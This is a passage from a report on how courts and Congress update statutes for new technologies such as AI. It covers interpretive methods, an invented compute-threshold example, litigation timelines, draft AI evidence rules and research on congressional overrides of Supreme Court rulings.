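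Parliament had meanwhile extended the exemption to electronic newspapers from May 1, 2020, which settled the rule for future sales almost three years before the court finished interpreting the old one.

### The technology canon

American textualists distrust appeals to a statute's purpose because legislators and lobbyists can plant convenient statements in committee reports. Finnegan proposes a "technology canon," a rule of interpretation that relies on other evidence. The canon applies when a technology differs materially from anything available when the statute passed but still fairly fits the statute's words. The judge should then read those words in light of the "mischief," an old legal term for the real-world problem that prompted the statute.

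In April 1986, a man calling himself Captain Midnight broke into HBO's satellite signal to protest its prices. Prosecutors could charge him only with a misdemeanor, and that year Congress made interfering with a satellite a felony. A judge looking for the mischief behind this law, meaning the problem it was passed to address, would consult news coverage and expert reports on such incidents rather than guess what senators would have thought of later inventions. In *The Mischief Rule*, Bray (2021) argues that this inquiry helps a judge decide how far a law reaches when its words could be read broadly or narrowly, and that it helps defeat clever evasions.

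Finnegan supports the canon mainly because he thinks a company's survival shouldn't depend on which kind of judge it draws. He compares Aereo with ReDigi, a marketplace for used digital music. ReDigi's software deleted a song from the seller's devices as it moved the file to its own server, so only one copy stayed in circulation. People may resell a record they own, and ReDigi thought the same rule should protect its users. In 2013 a federal court applied the Copyright Act's text and held that the upload made an unlawful new copy. A judge who asked what the service did, as Breyer did with Aereo, might have seen an ordinary resale. Aereo went out of business because of a purposive ruling and ReDigi because of a textualist one, and both might have survived if their judges had been swapped.

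Even a leading textualist has interpreted an old statute by its purpose. In 1987 Judge Frank Easterbrook applied a Wisconsin statute, last amended in 1935, that let a farmer in debt keep "one hay loader" and "one mower." The farmer in the case owned a baler and a haybine. Easterbrook held that the statute covered both because it was meant to let farmers keep a minimal set of equipment for working their fields.

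The canon doesn't remove the difficulty about the 1991 robocall law, since a judge can also describe a mischief broadly or narrowly. Finnegan admits that the evidence may support opposing conclusions and doesn't say how the cases he discusses should be decided. His canon may still be an improvement, because the evidence comes from people who had less reason to try to influence a later lawsuit. But most textualists have rejected or ignored the mischief rule.

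### Objections and replies

Critics say that judges who update statutes are taking over the legislature's work. After *Quintavalle*, the Progress Educational Trust's *Shoddy judgement from law lords* included a complaint that the judges had legalized cloning without a parliamentary vote. Purposive judges can reply that they are still serving the legislature's aim. Eskridge can't make that argument, so he relies on the legislature's power to override the court. His reply works better in Britain, where a government usually controls Parliament, than in the United States, where the bills to undo *Duguid* had made no progress after five years.

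Calabresi's better reply is that leaving an old rule alone also favors somebody. In 1922 the Supreme Court exempted professional baseball from antitrust law. It kept the exemption in 1972, partly because Congress had let it stand for so long. Justice Thurgood Marshall dissented, arguing that the players had trouble getting Congress to act for them.

*Major Technological Questions* argues, to the contrary, that courts should by default doubt whether any old statute or precedent controls a major new technological question, such as how to regulate cryptocurrency. This respects the limits of what past legislators decided. But it also leaves a powerful technology with few rules at first, and its makers then need only block new legislation to keep it that way.

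Purposive interpretation can be unpredictable, but so can textualism, as the split among appeals courts before *Duguid* showed. The purposive method is less predictable mainly in borderline cases, where a company can't tell how closely its product can resemble an old technology before the old statute applies.

Criminal law is the hardest case for updating. Nathan Van Buren, a Georgia police officer, searched a police database in exchange for money, and a jury convicted him under a 1986 computer crime law of "exceeding authorized access." The Supreme Court reversed in 2021 because he was allowed to use the database, whatever his motive. Finnegan found that a congressional research office had reported in 1986 that misuse by insiders was a far bigger problem than outside hackers, so reading the law in light of the problem it addressed would have favored conviction. But few computer users would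 have known about that report, and the broad reading could also have made it a federal crime to break a website's terms of use. The law professor Orin Kerr told the Court that he had broken Facebook's terms himself by changing his hometown on the site.

The American tradition of reading unclear criminal statutes in the defendant's favor already solves part of this problem, and a court could also update criminal statutes only to narrow them. The British judges in *Quintavalle* instead widened a criminal prohibition, though nobody was on trial and the ruling gave scientists notice.

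*Quintavalle* gives some support to the argument that judicial fixes discourage legislation, since Parliament rushed to act when the High Court read the 1990 Act narrowly. But human cloning alarmed people across the political spectrum, and the government had the votes. The later broad reading didn't stop Parliament from rewriting the definition of an embryo in 2008. Together with Congress's inaction after *Duguid*, this suggests that whether legislatures act depends more on who is harmed and who controls the legislature than on how judges read the statute.

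### A model below the threshold

Some AI laws apply only to models trained with more than a certain amount of computation. This invented example shows what each method can do when such a rule goes out of date.

In year 0 a legislature finds that the largest AI models might help people make biological weapons, and that training computation is the best available sign of a dangerous model. It requires developers to test any model "trained using more than 10²⁶ operations" before releasing it. In year 3 a company releases a model trained using 3 × 10²⁵ operations, less than a third of the threshold. But the model uses 10¹⁷ operations on each answer, where the older models used 10¹⁵, and this makes it as capable as the models the legislature worried about. The company doesn't test it, and the regulator sues.

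The times below are guesses informed by two cases. *Aereo* took about two years from lawsuit to final ruling, and *Quintavalle* took sixteen months from its first ruling to its last.

| Method | Does the statute cover the new model? | Time to a ruling | Main risk of error |
|---|---|---|---|
| Textualist | No | About 1 year | A dangerous model goes untested |
| Purposive | No, unless the company evaded the number | 1 to 2 years | The same, plus disputes over what counts as evasion |
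| Dynamic | Probably not yet, but more likely as the number ages | 2 to 3 years | The judge picks a poor measure of danger |
| Calabresi | Only after the court revises the threshold | 3 years or more | The court undoes a deliberate compromise |

A textualist judge can decide quickly because nobody disputes the numbers. If the losing side accepts the ruling, the law is clear within a year, but the gap stays open until the legislature amends the statute.

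A purposive judge can see that the legislature wanted dangerous models tested, but no reading of "more than 10²⁶" includes 3 × 10²⁵, so Hart and Sacks's limit applies. The technology canon fails too, because the model doesn't fairly fall within the words. The purpose isn't entirely clear either, since the legislature may have chosen a high number to spare small developers the cost of testing. Purposive interpretation would help against evasion. If a company trained two halves of a model with 6 × 10²⁵ operations each and then joined them, a purposive judge would add the halves together and apply the statute.

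Eskridge's judge would probably also refuse in year 3, since the text is clear and recent. By year 10, if the legislature had done nothing and most dangerous models fell below the threshold, changed circumstances would weigh more. The judge might then count the computation a model uses to answer questions as a kind of training. But the new model would cross the threshold only after 700 million answers, too late for testing before release. A much weaker chatbot, trained with 10²⁵ operations and using 10¹⁵ for each answer, would cross it after 90 billion answers. The judge could avoid these problems by treating the threshold as a stand-in for ability and applying the statute to every model as capable as those of year 0. Developers would then have to guess which test of ability the court would use.

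Under Calabresi's approach, a judge could revise the threshold openly, but the test suits slower kinds of change. The judge considers whether a statute still fits the surrounding law, which has hardly changed after three years, even though the facts have. The majority that passed the statute may still be in office. Striking out only the number would extend the testing duty to every student project, while striking out the whole duty would exempt every model. The judge's most useful option would be to warn that the court will extend the duty to equally capable models unless the legislature acts within, say, eighteen months. The legislature could then defend or replace its number, but dangerous models could be released untested while it decided.

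## How a lawsuit becomes a general rule, and how long it takes

A judge can't apply any method of interpretation until someone sues. In the threshold example, the regulator sued promptly and nobody settled, but most real disputes end before a court issues a ruling that would help the next person with the same problem. When a court does rule, its ruling at first applies in only part of the country.

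### From injury to judgment

Noah Duguid's case against Facebook went through most of the stages. He sued in 2015, a year after the texts. The trial judge dismissed the case in 2017, the Ninth Circuit revived it in 2019, and the Supreme Court ended it in 2021 without a jury ever hearing it.

Federal courts hear a case only if the plaintiff has standing, which means a concrete injury, already suffered or about to happen, that the defendant caused and a court can remedy. Duguid's injury was the unwanted texts he received. Someone who merely fears an untested AI model has no such injury, so a duty to test has to come from a statute.

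Many injured people never reach a judge because the terms of service they accepted send disputes to an arbitrator. Federal law makes courts enforce most arbitration clauses. Arbitrators usually work in private and their decisions aren't precedent, so a thousand customers could win without changing the law for anyone else. Duguid had no Facebook account, so he hadn't accepted any such terms.

If the case stays in court, the defendant usually asks the judge to dismiss it. The judge assumes that everything in the complaint is true and decides whether the plaintiff would then be entitled to anything. When the dispute is about what a statute means, this ruling can give the first answer without any evidence. If the case survives, the two sides exchange documents and question each other's witnesses under oath. In a case about an AI product, they may need experts to explain why the model did what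 it did. Either side can then ask the judge to decide the case without a trial by arguing that the important facts aren't in doubt.

Half of the federal civil cases that ended in the year to June 2026 took 6.9 months or less, according to U.S. Courts' *U.S. District Court — Judicial Caseload Profile*. For cases that reached trial, the median wait was 33.7 months, and in the District of Columbia it was 66.4 months. The 6.9-month figure is an unreliable guide because it was 22.5 months a year earlier, when judges cleared a large backlog of old cases. It also measures the time until a case ends, and cases often end without a ruling on the law.

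U.S. Courts' *Table C-5* shows how far civil cases get before they end. Of the 355,243 that ended in the year to September 2025, 52,285 ended before any court action and 276,057 ended after some court action but before a pretrial conference, where the judge and lawyers plan the trial. Only 1,462, about four in every thousand, reached trial. The table doesn't separate settlements from dismissals, which matters because a dismissal may come with reasons that other judges can use, while a settlement almost never does.

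Settlement can also skew the rules that courts do make. A company that faces hundreds of similar suits can settle the ones it expects to lose and fight the ones it expects to win. A person who sues only once has little reason to turn down a good offer just to set a precedent.

### From one court to the whole country

The losing side can appeal. In civil cases other than prisoners' petitions, the median appeal took 11.5 months in the year to September 2025, according to U.S. Courts' *Table B-4A*. Written arguments took about five of those months. The median ranged from 8.6 months in the Eighth Circuit, in the Midwest, to 13.8 months in the Ninth, where many of the large AI companies are based.

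The median appeal ruling came 30.4 months after the plaintiff first sued. That is shorter than the median wait for a trial, because most cases that reach an appeals court never went to trial. A dispute over the meaning of a statute can therefore produce a precedent sooner than a dispute over what a machine did and why.

An appeals court usually sits in panels of three judges, and the first panel to publish a ruling on a question generally binds every later panel in that circuit. Only the Supreme Court, a larger group of the circuit's own judges or a new statute can then change the rule. Other circuits can disagree, and they often do. The Congressional Research Service's *The U.S. Courts of Appeals* (2026) lists 106 decisions from 2025 that created or widened a circuit split and still stood in February 2026. The list covers only topics of interest to Congress.

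The Supreme Court decides too few cases to keep up with the appeals courts. In the 2024 fiscal year, the twelve regional appeals courts published 3,369 precedential opinions. In its 2024 term, the Supreme Court received 3,856 cases and decided 68 after argument. About 70% of the cases it takes involve an apparent conflict between lower courts, but a conflict alone isn't enough, because under its rules the Court also considers whether the question is important.

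The official figures above don't cover the Supreme Court, so the last line of this table relies on two cases from earlier in the report. The Court ruled almost fifteen months after the appeals court in *Aereo* and almost twenty-two months after it in *Duguid*.

| Point reached | Time | Who must follow the result |
|---|---|---|
| Case ends in the trial court | 6.9 months after filing | The parties, if there is a ruling at all |
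| Trial | 33.7 months after filing | The parties |
| Appeal ruling | 30.4 months after filing | Courts in one circuit, if the judges publish it as precedent |
| Supreme Court ruling | 15 to 22 months after the appeal ruling | The whole country |

A case that moved up through the courts to the Supreme Court without detours would take about four years from filing to a national rule. That is close to a best case, because the justices often wait until several circuit courts have ruled on the question, each in a separate lawsuit.

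### Splits that stay open and rulings that stay put

Deborah Beim and Kelly Rader found in 2019 that the Supreme Court resolves only about a third of circuit splits. In *Resolving Circuit Splits*, Rinder (2026) uses this result to argue that all three branches should do more to publicize splits. The justices can act only if the losing side petitions them. A litigant may run out of money or settle, and a company may accept a bad rule in one circuit rather than risk one everywhere.

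Some splits are also smaller than the lawyers claim. In a sample of petitions from 1986 to 1993, law clerks thought that only 14% of the alleged conflicts were genuine, and the Court agreed to hear only about 16% of the genuine ones. For about two-thirds of splits, then, there is no dependable date by which the courts will settle the rule.

Correcting a rule takes even longer. Pew Research Center's *How often does the Supreme Court overturn its own decisions?* counts 236 rulings that overturned an earlier one, out of 29,202 since the Court's founding. In the twenty terms to 2024, 21 of 1,471 rulings did so. The overturned decisions had stood for about 29 years on average, and those overturned in the last twenty terms had stood for about 38.

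These averages don't show how long a typical mistake takes to correct. They leave out every bad ruling that still stands, which makes the Court look quicker than it is. They also leave out rulings that Congress overrode by passing a law, and the justices are especially reluctant to overturn their readings of statutes because they expect Congress to fix any mistakes. Still, the Court has sometimes moved quickly. Of the overturned decisions, 71 had lasted a decade or less, and the first, overturned in 1810, was two years old.

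Courts can also change a rule without overturning a precedent. A judge can "distinguish" the precedent by holding that the new case differs from it in a way that matters. Most change in the common law happens this way, and no official statistic measures it.

### Does judge-made law improve with time?

Economists have studied whether distinguishing cases in this way improves the law over time. In 1973 Richard Posner, later a federal appeals judge, suggested that common law tends toward efficient rules, meaning rules that leave people better off overall. Nicola Gennaioli and Andrei Shleifer tested the idea in a mathematical model, first in the working paper *The Evolution of Precedent* and then in a 2007 article. They assumed that judges have personal biases and that changing a precedent takes some effort.

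Their model is easiest to follow with an invented case about sidewalk delivery robots. Let *s* be a robot's speed and *d* the density of the crowd around it, each on a scale from 0 to 1, with every combination equally likely. Suppose the best rule makes the owner pay for an injury when

*s* + *d* > 1.

The first case is only about speed, and the judge rules that the owner pays when *s* is above 0.5. This rule gives the wrong answer in a quarter of all possible cases, such as when a slow robot is in a packed street. A later judge keeps the precedent but distinguishes it because the new case involves a crowd. Now the owner of a slow robot also pays if *d* is above 0.75, and the owner of a fast one is excused if *d* is below 0.25. The rule is now wrong in one case in eight.

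The second judge might instead hate robots and make the owner pay every time, which would be wrong in half of all cases. Gennaioli and Shleifer argue that biases differ from judge to judge and tend to cancel out, while the facts that judges add to the rule stay in it. Under plausible conditions the law therefore improves on average, though it reaches the best rule only in very special circumstances.

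Giacomo Ponzetto and Patricio Fernandez compared case law with statutes in a 2008 article. In its simplest form, their idea is that precedent binds judges only partly, so each ruling is a compromise:

new rule = *w* × old rule + (1 − *w*) × the judge's own view

Here *w* is the weight of precedent, between 0 and 1. Over many rulings the judges' individual quirks average out, and the rule settles near the view they share. The paper concluded that case law has the advantage over statutes when the best rule stays the same.

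Suppose *w* is 0.8 and an invention makes the old rule wrong. If judges on average know the right answer, the formula implies that three rulings close about half of the gap between the old rule and the right one, and ten close about nine-tenths. A state whose appeals courts reach the question every other year would need two decades for those ten rulings. If *w* were 0.5, three or four rulings would close nine-tenths of the gap, but each judge's quirks would move the law much more.

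AI makes the problem harder because the best rule may keep changing. If it moves in one direction by the same amount between rulings, then with *w* at 0.8 the courts' rule stays about four rulings' worth of change behind.

Niblett, Posner and Shleifer (2010) then tested the theory in *The Evolution of a Legal Rule*, using 461 state appeals from 1970 to 2005 about construction disputes. All of them involved the economic loss rule, under which a person who loses only money through someone's careless work can't sue for negligence and has to rely on a contract. If a builder fits windows badly and they let in the rain, the owner can't use negligence law to recover the cost of refitting them, but can sue for furniture the rain ruins.

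The courts applied the rule in about 63% of the cases. In about 25% they used an exception that most states accept, such as fraud, and in the other 12% they used one that courts elsewhere had rejected. Both kinds of exception became rarer for about twenty years, as the theory predicts. In the last decade the rejected exceptions became more common again, and the law did not settle on any version of the rule. A study that ended in the mid-1990s would have found the states close to agreement.

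In Colorado, a builder could owe a homeowners' association a duty of care without a contract between them, but in neighboring Utah, a builder in nearly the same position owed no such duty. Dissents were about twice as common when a court used one of the unusual exceptions as when it used an accepted one, so judges were less sure of the unusual ones.

Courts should have found it easy to agree on a rule for construction, because the industry is similar from state to state and its technology hardly changed in those years. But the study covers one rule in one industry, and its authors chose a rule on the disputed border between contract and negligence. They expect courts to agree faster on less controversial questions. They also admit that judges may have seen differences between the cases that don't appear in the written opinions. Still, the study is relevant to AI because liability for AI products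 falls largely under the same kind of state common law.

### The case for leaving AI to the judges

Some scholars still think the courts should be the ones to adapt the law. In *Law Proofing the Future*, Dickinson (2026) argues that people greet each new technology with wonder, then fear, then legislation, and he traces the pattern from the printing press through elevators and magazines to ChatGPT. He says the law of fraud, negligence, contract and defamation is already general enough to cover the harms, and that new technology should change the law only in ways that are "rare, modest, and general."

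Dickinson argues that technology statutes require legislators to guess where a technology is going and write the guess into law before anyone knows enough to make a good one. Dickinson also argues that large companies, which have the most at stake and the best lobbyists, shape the rules in ways that keep out smaller rivals, and that agencies then have to follow such heavy procedures that they stop updating the rules. A judge needs to know much less, because the injury has already happened and only one dispute has to be decided.

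This last point is a good one, and legislatures can be quick to panic and slow to revise. But some of his complaints apply to courts too. Big companies can shape precedent by choosing which cases to settle, and they can keep customers out of court with arbitration clauses. Precedents also become outdated, as the Pew figures show. One of his case studies, the Computer Fraud and Abuse Act of 1986, is a fair example of a bad technology statute. But the Supreme Court didn't reject the broad reading of it until Van Buren in 2021, so it also shows how long courts can take.

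His argument is weakest where harm is severe. Lawsuits deter carelessness only if the defendant can pay for the damage, and a company whose model helped someone cause a pandemic could not. General law can also differ between states, as the builders in Colorado and Utah found out.

Dickinson thinks the law shouldn't chase technology, so he partly wants a slow answer, and he doesn't claim that courts are fast. Someone who agrees with him will think the delays in the timetable above are justified. The remaining disagreement is about how much harm happens while the courts work, and to whom.

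### Will AI speed the courts up or clog them?

How fast common law develops depends partly on how many disputes reach a judge, and AI may change that number. Thompson (2026) argues in *Hyperlaw* that cheaper legal work will make fewer cases settle. A plaintiff accepts any offer above the expected award minus the cost of going to trial, and a defendant pays anything up to the expected award plus that cost. They can settle only if these ranges overlap, which becomes less likely as trial costs fall.

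Suppose $100,000 is at stake. The plaintiff thinks the claim has a 60% chance of winning, the defendant thinks it has a 40% chance, and a trial would cost each of them $15,000. The plaintiff will take anything over $45,000 and the defendant will pay up to $55,000, so they can settle. If AI cuts the cost of a trial to $8,000 each, the plaintiff wants at least $52,000 and the defendant will pay no more than $48,000, so they go to court.

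AI also helps lawyers write fuller contracts, which prevents disputes. Thompson therefore expects the clearest speed-up in injury law, where the parties usually have no contract. Common law took decades to adjust to railroads, but he thinks it might adjust to driverless cars in a decade or less. He also says that courts facing many more cases could raise their fees or tighten their rules on standing, which would undo the speed-up.

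So far there is evidence of more lawsuits, but not of better law. *The New Pro Se* (Cohen-Sasson, 2026) covers about 2.8 million federal civil filings from 2008 to 2025, excluding prisoners' petitions. People without lawyers brought 11.33% of the cases before the release of ChatGPT in November 2022 and 16.94% afterward. Their share was almost flat before the release and kept climbing after it. Their filings rose from about 4,150 a quarter to about 6,420, while filings by plaintiffs with lawyers fell slightly.

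Nobody observed these people using AI, so the timing doesn't prove the cause. But Cohen-Sasson looked for signs of AI writing in a sample of complaints from two large categories and, after allowing for false alarms, found them in about 14% of the recent complaints that didn't use a court's standard form. These complaints cited more law than the others, but judges dismissed them more often (61.1% against 53.6%), and they were no more likely to win.

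Failed complaints take up judges' time and seldom produce useful precedent, so this looks more like clogged courts than the faster legal evolution Thompson predicted. The clogging was modest in this study, though, with total filings up only 2.9%. Thompson's prediction is also mainly about cheaper lawyers and fewer settlements, and counting people without lawyers doesn't test that.

Even if he is right, AI would speed up some stages and not others. More trials and appeals would bring first decisions sooner and give judges more chances to distinguish old rulings. They would also give the circuits more chances to disagree. If the Supreme Court still decided about 68 argued cases a term, the wait for a settled rule could grow.

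### The judiciary's own rule on AI evidence

Congress also lets federal judges draft the courts' rules of procedure and evidence. A proposed rule goes through two committees, public comment, the judiciary's governing body and the Supreme Court, and then Congress can block it. This process is much closer to legislating than to deciding a case, and it has been slow on AI.

An expert witness who relies on an AI tool already has to show that the tool is reliable, but a technician who "pressed the button" on a facial recognition system without knowing how it works may be able to present the match without showing that the system is reliable. The Advisory Committee on Evidence Rules (2026) spent three years on this narrow problem and on deepfakes. In August 2025 it published a draft Rule 707, which would have applied the expert standard to "machine-generated" evidence that a party offers without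 an expert.

Many commenters, including the ACLU, said courts needed a rule now. Others said there was no problem yet, and most thought "machine-generated" covered too much. In May 2026 the committee declined to recommend the rule and rewrote it. The new draft covers only artificial intelligence, normally requires an expert to explain the system, and requires parties to give notice before using the evidence. It leaves judges some room to accept other proof of reliability, partly because some commenters thought AI systems might one day be able to validate themselves.

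The committee also chose to study a survey of nearly 1,000 judges, according to Overley's *Judiciary Panel Punts AI Rules, Mulls Judges' Survey Results* (2026). It scheduled an October symposium on whether the rules are necessary, according to *Suggested Topics and Questions for Consideration by the Advisory Committee*, a submission from LCJ, a group of corporate and defense lawyers. By November, officials were "inching toward mothballing" the project, Law360's *Judiciary Stuck In AI Rulemaking Rut As Attys, Judges Protest* reported. Even if they revive it, no version can take effect before about mid-2029, Bloomberg Law's *Proposed FRE 707 Stalls* (2026) estimates. That would be roughly six years after the committee began, longer than an ordinary case takes to go from filing to the Supreme Court.

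Ontario's Civil Rules Committee got further. It drafted rules on AI-generated evidence and deepfakes and expected to have the text in November 2026, according to *Ontario to formalize civil procedure rules on AI-generated evidence* (Wilbur, 2026).

In an abstract reproduced in Solum (2026), *Bellin on Evidence Law's AI Problem*, Vanderbilt law professor Jeffrey Bellin suggests that the American delay may do limited harm, since the existing rules already handle most AI evidence. But he agrees that no rule squarely stops a police officer from testifying that ChatGPT identified the culprit. The title of his article points to the rule against hearsay, which keeps out most secondhand statements. A judge who looks to a rule's purpose might extend the hearsay rule to chatbots, since nobody can cross-examine one, but a textualist would have trouble doing so because the federal rules define a statement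 as something a person asserts.

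## How Congress corrects the courts: the evidence on overrides

The justices count on Congress to fix their misreadings of statutes, but the bills to override *Duguid* have stalled for five years. One example doesn't show how Congress usually responds. Since 1991, scholars have been counting the overrides that Congress passed and measuring how long they took.

### How researchers count overrides

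*Congressional Overrides of Supreme Court Statutory Interpretation Decisions, 1967–2011* (Christiansen and Eskridge, 2014) has the fullest count, with 286 overrides of 275 Supreme Court decisions. There are more overrides than decisions because Congress sometimes needs a second try. In 1978, for example, the Court stopped a $100 million dam to protect a small fish called the snail darter. Congress quickly created a process for exempting projects from the Endangered Species Act, and when that process didn't save the dam, it passed another statute that did.

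They counted a statute as an override if it rejected the Court's rule outright, if it would have changed the result of the original case, or if it would change only the results of later cases. They left out responses to constitutional rulings and statutes that simply wrote a ruling into law.

Overrides are hard to find. Eskridge's first count, published in 1991, relied on congressional committee reports that mentioned a decision. Nourse points out that this method misses more and more overrides because many bills now bypass the committees. For the new study, Christiansen and Eskridge also looked up the Court's decisions since the mid-1960s in Westlaw, a legal database that flags precedents that a statute may have replaced. They read the statutes behind the flags and found that about half were not overrides.

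| Period | Overrides | Mean years from decision to override | Median years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1970s | 68 | 10.76 | 3.81 |
| 1980s | 75 | 10.50 | 4.44 |
| 1990s | 104 | 9.28 | 4.69 |
| 2000s | 28 | 20.93 | 7.84 |
| All, 1967–2011 | 286 | 11.39 | 4.64 |

The mean times from decision to override are much higher than the medians because Congress occasionally overrides a very old decision. A 2005 statute on class actions partly overrode a ruling from 1806. Without that ruling and one from 1889, the mean for the 2000s falls to about ten years. The median is therefore a better guide to the typical override. Slightly more than half of all overrides came within five years of the decision.

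### Cable television, 1968 to 1976

Two of the 275 decisions are the cable television rulings that came up in *Aereo*. Congress reversed both in the Copyright Act of 1976. The first concerned Fortnightly, a cable company serving West Virginia homes that had trouble receiving broadcasts. United Artists, which owned the copyright in some of the films Fortnightly carried, sued under the Copyright Act of 1909.

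In 1968 the Supreme Court held that the cable company Fortnightly didn't "perform" the films, and so owed nothing, because it only helped viewers receive what the stations had broadcast. The justices said they had to read a 1909 law in light of drastic changes in technology, much as Eskridge later recommended. The Solicitor General, who represents the federal government before the Court, had suggested a compromise between the cable companies and the copyright owners, but the Court replied that this was a job for Congress. In 1974 it applied the same rule to cable companies that imported programs from distant cities.

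Congress had started to rewrite the 1909 law before the first ruling, but the bill stalled, largely over cable. The new Act became law in October 1976. It made cable companies liable for the programs they carried, but it also gave them the compulsory license, with set fees, that FilmOn later tried to use. The Court could decide whether cable companies infringed copyright, but it had no power to write a fee schedule or set up a body to divide the money.

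Christiansen and Eskridge count two overrides here, one that took about eight years and four months and another that took about two years and seven months. But both rulings applied the same rule, which stood for the whole eight years. The second override looks fast only because Congress had not yet overridden the first ruling when the second came. The same thing can happen whenever Congress rewrites a whole field of law and overrides several decisions at once. The 1976 Act overrode six decisions, and the Bankruptcy Reform Act of 1978 overrode ten.

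### Rebukes and updates

In the most famous overrides, Congress rejects a ruling it considers wrong. Lilly Ledbetter sued Goodyear for paying her less than men, and in 2007 the Supreme Court held that she had sued too late because the company had made its pay decisions years earlier. Justice Ruth Bader Ginsburg wrote in dissent that Congress could correct the ruling. Twenty months later, Congress passed the Lilly Ledbetter Fair Pay Act, under which each discriminatory paycheck restarts the time limit for filing a claim.

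Christiansen and Eskridge call an override restorative when its supporters say that the Court misread the law and that Congress is restoring it. About a fifth of the overridden decisions fall in this group. About two-thirds of the overrides are updates, in which Congress has little objection to how the Court read the old law but wants a different rule because values or circumstances have changed. Fewer than one in ten mainly clear up confusion.

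Congress overrides a decision much sooner when its main purpose is to correct a "bad interpretation." The median wait for these overrides was just under two and a half years. Restorative overrides took an average of 3.52 years, and all others took 13.18 years.

Fast-changing AI will mostly require Congress to update statutes. Suppose a court reads a statute sensibly, and five years later AI can do something that makes that reading absurd. No judge has made a mistake, and no group has just lost a famous case, so Congress has little reason to hurry.

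The 13-year average exaggerates the delay, however, because Christiansen and Eskridge measure from the day of the ruling, not from the day the facts changed. The 1806 ruling on federal jurisdiction, for example, may have worked well for much of the 199 years before Congress overrode it. Updates therefore take less time than the table suggests, but we can't tell from these data how much less.

### What the median leaves out

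The median of 4.64 years covers only rulings that Congress overrode. Because it leaves out rulings still waiting for an override, it understates how long Congress takes to correct the courts.

Hettinger and Zorn (2005), in *Explaining the incidence and timing of congressional responses*, dealt with this problem by separating whether Congress ever overrides a ruling from how long it takes. They found that the features of a case influence whether an override comes at all, while the politics of Congress and the Court dominate its timing. Their distinction suggests a simple calculation:

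chance of correction within 5 years = chance that Congress ever overrides the ruling × share of overrides that come within 5 years

The second factor is a little over half for most of the period. The first factor depends on how many statutory cases the Court decides. Christiansen and Eskridge used 1,014 such decisions from 1984 to 2006, which cover more than 90% of the Court's statutory cases in those years. That implies between 44 and 49 a year in total. The table below uses 47 and assumes that both the Court and Congress continue at the pace of that period.

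| Period | Overrides per year | Chance of an override at any time | Chance within 5 years |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990s | 10.4 | 22% | About 11% |
| 2000s | 2.8 | 6% | Under 3% |
| 1967–2011 | 6.4 | 14% | About 7% |

These are rough estimates. The last row is probably too high, because the Court decided more cases each year before the late 1980s. But even in the best decade, Congress had left about nine in ten rulings on statutes untouched after five years.

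Uribe, Spriggs and Hansford (2014), in *The Influence of Congressional Preferences on Legislative Overrides of Supreme Court Decisions*, report a still lower rate. They followed each of the 5,484 decisions the Court made from 1946 to 1990, checking every year until 1990 whether Congress had overridden it. They found 197 overrides in 115,033 decision-years, or one per 584. At that rate, a ruling has less than a 1% chance of being overridden in any five-year period. Their rate is lower partly because they included constitutional rulings, which Congress has less power to change, and partly because they found overrides only through legislative histories.

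Most rulings don't need fixing, so these figures don't show how often Congress corrects mistakes. If one ruling in five needed changing, and Congress overrode only those, the 3% figure for the 2000s would mean it corrected about one mistake in seven within five years. If one in twenty needed changing, it would have corrected more than half. There is no agreed list of the Court's mistakes, so we can't tell from the data which estimate is closer.

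### Why overrides became rare

Overrides peaked in the 1990s, when four successive two-year Congresses overrode 86 decisions. The Civil Rights Act of 1991 overrode twelve of these, most of them recent rulings, that had made it harder to sue employers for discrimination. A 1996 law on terrorism and the death penalty overrode fourteen, almost all to make it harder for prisoners to challenge their convictions. The number fell sharply after 1998, though every Congress up to 2011 overrode at least three decisions.

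Law professor Richard Hasen had reported an earlier and deeper fall. In a 2013 article, he counted an average of 12 overrides per two-year Congress from 1975 to 1990 and 2.8 from 2001 to 2012. Christiansen and Eskridge found about twice as many for the 2000s and a peak in the 1990s. Hasen had relied on committee reports, which by then contained much less about court decisions.

Their method has the opposite weakness, since Westlaw can take years to record an override. They checked how long it usually took and concluded that overrides recorded late might add a few to the count but couldn't explain most of the drop.

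In a reply written with James Buatti, Hasen argued that the larger count mixed "conscious" overrides, where Congress shows that it had a particular ruling in mind, with others. He thought scholars studying how Congress and the Court deal with each other should count only the conscious ones. One entry on the longer list, the Court's 1984 ruling that allowed people to tape television shows at home, shows why he might object. Christiansen and Eskridge say that Congress overrode this ruling in the Digital Millennium Copyright Act of 1998. But home taping stayed legal, and the Act mainly forbids breaking digital locks on copyrighted works or selling tools for doing so.

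Christiansen, Eskridge and Thypin-Bermeo, in *The Conscious Congress* (2015), answer that Congress's awareness is hard to detect and often irrelevant. A sponsor may keep quiet about the Court to avoid a fight. The 1996 law had no definitive committee report, but the staff who drafted it plainly knew the Court's rules, since they copied some and tightened others. The broader count is the right one for measuring how long a bad rule lasts, because it doesn't matter to the person stuck with the rule whether Congress was thinking of the Court when it changed it. Hasen's count is more useful for judging whether Congress pays attention when a justice asks for help.

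They also disagree about why overrides declined. Hasen blames the growing distance between the parties. The model Uribe and colleagues use shows how that distance could prevent overrides. Suppose positions run from −1 (most liberal) to 1 (most conservative), and a bill needs the support of one senator at −0.3 and another at 0.3. A ruling at 0.2 is safe from an override, because moving it in either direction would lose one of them. Both senators would support moving a ruling at 0.5 to the left, so Congress could override it. But if the parties move apart and the two senators now stand at −0.6 and 0.6, Congress can no longer override that ruling either.

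Christiansen and Eskridge reply that the parties were already moving apart in the 1990s, when overrides boomed. They attribute the later decline to a change in Congress's agenda. After the attacks of September 2001, Congress spent its time on terrorism, wars, tax cuts and economic rescue, where courts play a small part. When it returned to civil rights and court procedure, it passed four statutes between 2005 and 2009 that contained twelve overrides.

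Getting onto Congress's agenda probably matters regardless of what the parties are doing. In about half of the pairs that Uribe and colleagues studied, the ruling lay outside the safe zone, so the key legislators should all have preferred a change, but Congress almost never acted. Nourse similarly argues that an override must first get Congress's attention and then win enough support from both parties to reach 60 votes in the Senate.

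The decline in overrides has lasted longer than Christiansen and Eskridge hoped. In 2014 they expected overrides to recover eventually, but wrote that if Congress left *Vance v. Ball State University* (2013) alone for the rest of the decade, that would be evidence of a long-term decline. The ruling had narrowed protection against harassment at work and had the features that usually attract an override, but Congress did not override it in that time.

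### Which rulings Congress corrects

Christiansen and Eskridge compared the overridden decisions with the 1,014 others and found that Congress was more likely to override a ruling when the vote was close or the Court had rejected the federal government's position. The government wins almost 70% of its statutory cases in the Supreme Court, but it had won only about half of the ones that Congress later overrode. Congress was also more likely to act when the Court had read a regulation narrowly, except in tax and intellectual property.

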